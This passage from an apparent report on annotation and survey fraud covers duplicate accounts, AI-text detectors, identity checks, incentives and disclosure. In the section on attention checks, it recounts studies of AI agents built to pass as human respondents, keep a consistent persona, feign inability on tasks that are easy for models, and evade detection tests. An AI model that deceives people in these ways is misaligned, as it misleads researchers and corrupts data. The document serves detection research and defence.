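The same kind of evidence can suggest that one operator controls several accounts. Two honest workers who are each 80% accurate would agree on about 34 of 50 two-choice questions and would very rarely agree on all 50. But a platform with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs to check. If every worker were honest, fewer than one pair on average would match on all 50 questions by chance, but about 470 pairs would match on every question in a 30-question set. The real numbers would be higher because some questions mislead almost everyone.

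Partial copying is much harder to detect. If two people each paste from the same chatbot on a random 30% of tasks, the number of questions on which they can be expected to agree rises only from 34 to about 35 out of 50, which is well within ordinary variation.

Most pairs of accounts also have too few questions in common for a vendor to tell whether they are linked. With 40,000 comparisons and about 19 labels per person, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, fewer than 1% of pairs of annotators would share a comparison if the work were assigned at random. To find linked accounts, a vendor has to give everyone some of the same questions. Gold questions could also serve this purpose, because two accounts that make the same mistakes on them are more suspicious than two that are both right.

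A vendor can't tell from matching answers alone whether one person is using ten accounts or ten people are using the same chatbot. It needs other records, such as payment details, devices and internet addresses, though relatives or colleagues may share these. The distinction matters more for deciding whom to ban than for the data, since in both cases the ten labels provide little more information than one.

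Fraud is easier to notice when submissions arrive in a sudden rush. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. Responses jumped from 32 in the first three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that most were AI-generated. An operator who adds a few labels a day to a large vendor's project would not cause such a jump.

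### AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text do poorly on the short answers typical of this work. Xu and Malkin cite Lebrun and colleagues, who found detectors completely unusable, and Wu and colleagues, who found even the best unreliable in realistic conditions. Another study reported better results, but only with long narrative answers and a model trained separately for each question. Velutharambath and colleagues report that detectors are much less accurate when text has been paraphrased or differs from the text they were trained on. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect.

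People don't reliably recognise AI-written text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which readers recognised it only 40% of the time.

WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* lists several AI detectors and says that Pangram seems to outperform the others, while the instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects bar detectors. Both positions could be reasonable, since even the best detector may make too many mistakes to be used in deciding who keeps a job.

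A detector's false positive rate matters more when AI use is rare. Suppose a detector catches every AI-written answer but wrongly flags 9% of human ones, as the classifier in the 2023 Prolific experiment may have done. About 15% of its flags would be wrong if a third of all answers were AI-written, compared with about 90% if only 1% were.

A detector's error rate can also differ between groups of workers, which an overall rate doesn't show. In a hypothetical workforce where four fifths of honest workers are native speakers, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers overall could be flagging 2% of native speakers and 17% of everyone else. Such a gap is plausible because data vendors recruit worldwide, and people writing in a second language have more reason to run honest answers through a grammar or translation tool. A vendor would need to measure the error rate for these writers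 separately before acting on the detector's results.

### Attention checks and autonomous agents

An attention check is a simple instruction, such as to choose a particular option, meant to catch people who aren't reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that such safeguards were built to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and that language models can reliably follow complex instructions.

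Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, found that standard attention checks rarely catch an AI agent. He built the agent on OpenAI's o4-mini to complete surveys without human help, playing a person with a set age, income and education and keeping its answers consistent. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, 300 on each of 20 checks. When a question set a task meant to distinguish people from language models, the agent always gave the human response.

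The agent also never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. Questions about impossible experiences had removed most of the bogus respondents in Mercer's Pew study, but those respondents said yes to almost everything. Westwood also tried tasks that models find easy and people find hard, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. He didn't test whether the agent could get an account on a real platform.

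*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more hopeful results, from independent researchers who measured false positives properly. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that few people but many commercial AI agents failed. One examined typing patterns, others contained instructions that only software would read, and another required abilities people don't have. Together, the five flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that had simple instructions to avoid detection. Some of the rejected tests flagged more than 16% of the people, so a researcher who used them without this comparison would have mistaken many people for AI agents.

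Invited experts also built agents for the study that were meant to escape detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, attempted four of the tests and passed them every time. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

The undetected agent in the study cost about $17 an hour. That expense deters fraud in low-paid surveys much more than in expert labelling, where a contributor may earn several times as much. The figure is only a rough guide because labelling tasks would need a different agent, but vendors can't count on the expense to deter fraud. The study recommends changing the tests regularly, because evasion depended on knowing them.

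According to the study itself, these tests may miss a person who asks a chatbot for help with some answers. The contractors who lost work on OpenAI projects apparently did something closer to this than to having an agent do their whole job.

### Platforms' own authenticity checks

Prolific offers researchers an authenticity check for free-text answers. In the company's own test, the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch. With samples of this size, the check could still wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of people's surveys and miss a similar share of agents' surveys. The test covered five AI systems, including one that Prolific had built.

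Outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the tool, as Westwood objected. Some of the people debating how common AI agents are also have a stake in the answer. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) dispute his claim that AI contamination of surveys is real and substantial. They disclosed that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The independent results are therefore more useful for comparing platforms:

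| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from the rate among people tested in person, which supports its claim that agents are rare there. People who look up or paste answers can also fail, so the other platforms' failure rates aren't rates of AI agents.

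### Identity checks and monitoring

An identity check can show that an account has a real owner, but not whether the labels reflect that person's judgment. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* quotes Prolific's promise of "100% human, ID-checked participants", then reports a pilot study on the platform in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many may have had innocent reasons, but the researchers couldn't tell that from the identity check.

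The survey company Verasight verifies its participants more strictly than most. In *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, it says it requires a phone number with a major American carrier, matches details against public records such as the voter file, and expects people to answer from the place where they registered. These requirements should make it expensive to create hundreds of accounts. Yet 8.6% of Verasight's participants failed the independent tests, a significantly higher rate than among people tested in person, perhaps because verified people can still use chatbots.

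Asking for a photo at random times during paid work would make it harder to rent out a verified account, though it would also mean collecting far more images of honest workers' faces and homes.

Monitoring how people work is a more direct way to check whether they did the work themselves. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, switches between browser tabs and pasted text, and found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use. Checking typing patterns was the best single test in the seven-platform study. It flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and none of the people tested in person. But it missed the agent whose designer knew the tests, and over a third of the surveys in which a person helped one commercial agent.

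The perfect result for people probably overstates the method's accuracy. The participants sat with a researcher, so they had little reason to draft an answer elsewhere and paste it in, as honest people at home often do. Typing patterns also can't be used to check preference labels that take one click. Recording the whole screen would show a chatbot in another window, but not one on another device, and it could capture private messages and passwords. WU Vienna advises keeping only information about input patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never anything sensitive.

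Preventing AI use avoids some of this surveillance, but it can make the data worse. A direct request combined with a technical hurdle cut AI use by over 40% in the 2023 Prolific experiment. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI use on Prolific fell from four of 50 participants to none when the survey included a request to avoid AI, although a difference that small could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the data. People who had planned to use a chatbot may have given worse answers because they never intended to do the task themselves.

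### When cheating pays

The chance of getting caught deters people only if they have something to lose. A contributor might work 20 hours a week on comparisons that take six minutes each and pay $1.50, or $15 an hour. Using a chatbot cuts each comparison to two minutes and saves her about 13 hours a week. If she could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, that time is worth about $160 a week. If the vendor bans her, she loses the extra $3 an hour she earned over that other work, for as long as the project would have lasted.

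The table gives the chance of a ban above which one week of copying stops being worthwhile, assuming that she still gets paid for that week:

| Her next-best job pays | 26 weeks of work left | 4 weeks of work left |
|---|---|---|
| $12 an hour | 10% | 67% |
| $5 an hour | 1.3% | 8% |

A modest detection rate is enough to deter fraud when the work is steady and pays much better than the alternatives, but hardly any realistic rate would be enough for a short project at ordinary pay. Fast Company Middle East reports complaints that Scale's assignments and rates could be unpredictable, which would weaken deterrence in the same way. The threat of a ban is also weak when someone can replace a banned account for $70.

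Unrealistic time limits make this worse. If the vendor decides that each comparison should take four minutes and cuts the payment to $1, an honest contributor who still needs six minutes earns $10 an hour and would earn more in the $12 job. Someone using a chatbot earns $30 an hour and stays. The vendor could tighten its checks and still have a larger share of cheats because the lower pay drove out honest workers.

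Velutharambath and colleagues' survey offers only weak evidence that better pay and task conditions reduce AI use. Two of the 127 researchers who discussed the effects of AI use said it was less common when pay was fair, tasks were meaningful and people could finish in the time allowed. Many also recommended short, engaging tasks. None of this is a controlled test, and higher pay can attract impostors, so a vendor would have to try raising pay and measure the effect on both AI use and impostors.

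### Mistaken accusations

Even a small error rate adds up when checks are frequent. If a vendor gave 10,000 honest contributors a test with a 2.4% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 240. If it repeated the test monthly and the errors were independent, about a quarter of honest contributors would fail at least once in a year. But the same people might fail repeatedly because of the way they type or write, in which case fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but each of them would be flagged more often.

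Banning honest workers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If a vendor bans 10% of copiers and 5% of honest workers each week, honesty lowers a worker's weekly risk of a ban by only five percentage points. A worker who expects to lose the account anyway has less reason to protect it by working honestly.

A worker wrongly accused by a vendor may also struggle to appeal, especially where reviewers must keep their reasons secret, as on the OpenAI projects. Fast Company Middle East reports complaints that Scale's support staff were hard to reach, even about missing payments. Scale said that it was preventing fraud without locking out legitimate users and that it was resolving 90% of pay queries within three days, but neither statement shows how often it banned the wrong person.

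Separating decisions about data from decisions about people would reduce the harm. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including participants they suspected. A vendor could likewise set aside doubtful labels on fairly weak evidence, still pay for them, and require much stronger evidence before banning anyone. However, cheats would collect more money before they lost their accounts.

Researchers' own behaviour is a reason not to assume that crowd workers who use AI mean to cheat. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey about crowd workers' use of AI said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the survey hadn't prohibited.

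### What an evaluation report could disclose

A typical statement that "expert annotators" rated a model gives readers little to judge. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their rules for excluding answers and compare the results before and after exclusion. Developers could do the same for evaluations, and add enough about the workforce for readers to estimate how much fraud could matter:

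| Disclosure | What readers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of contributors, labels per person and the largest share from any one account | Judge whether one operator could have changed the result |
| Number of labels per item and how the evaluators combined them | Estimate how often a linked group could outvote everyone else |
| Rules on AI tools, and whether contributors saw model suggestions | Separate permitted AI help from fraud |
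| How the vendor verified qualifications, and for what share of people | Decide how much weight the word "expert" deserves |
| Types of check used, with measured error rates and the number of people removed | Estimate how much fraud remains and how many honest people were excluded |
| Agreement between the human labels and several chatbots, including the model under test | Look for signs that contributors copied from one of them |
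| Scores with and without suspicious labels | See whether the conclusion depends on them |

Agreement with a chatbot doesn't by itself show fraud, because honest people will often agree with a good model. Unusual agreement with one model's mistakes would be more informative, and outsiders could look for it if the developer released individual labels with anonymous contributor numbers. Averages alone wouldn't be enough for that or for calculating the conditioned score.

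Developers have good reason to keep current test questions secret, since the designer of the agent that passed every test it attempted knew the questions. They could still publish error rates and release old questions after replacing them.

Reporting scores both with and without suspicious labels would probably help readers most. The seven-platform study asked participants how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. The average rating from Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 from people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person result. Excluding responses can also introduce bias, because honest people flagged by mistake may hold different views from everyone else. But both figures together show readers that the result depends on who was excluded, and readers can be more cautious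 about a one-point lead between two models if it disappears when suspicious labels are removed.
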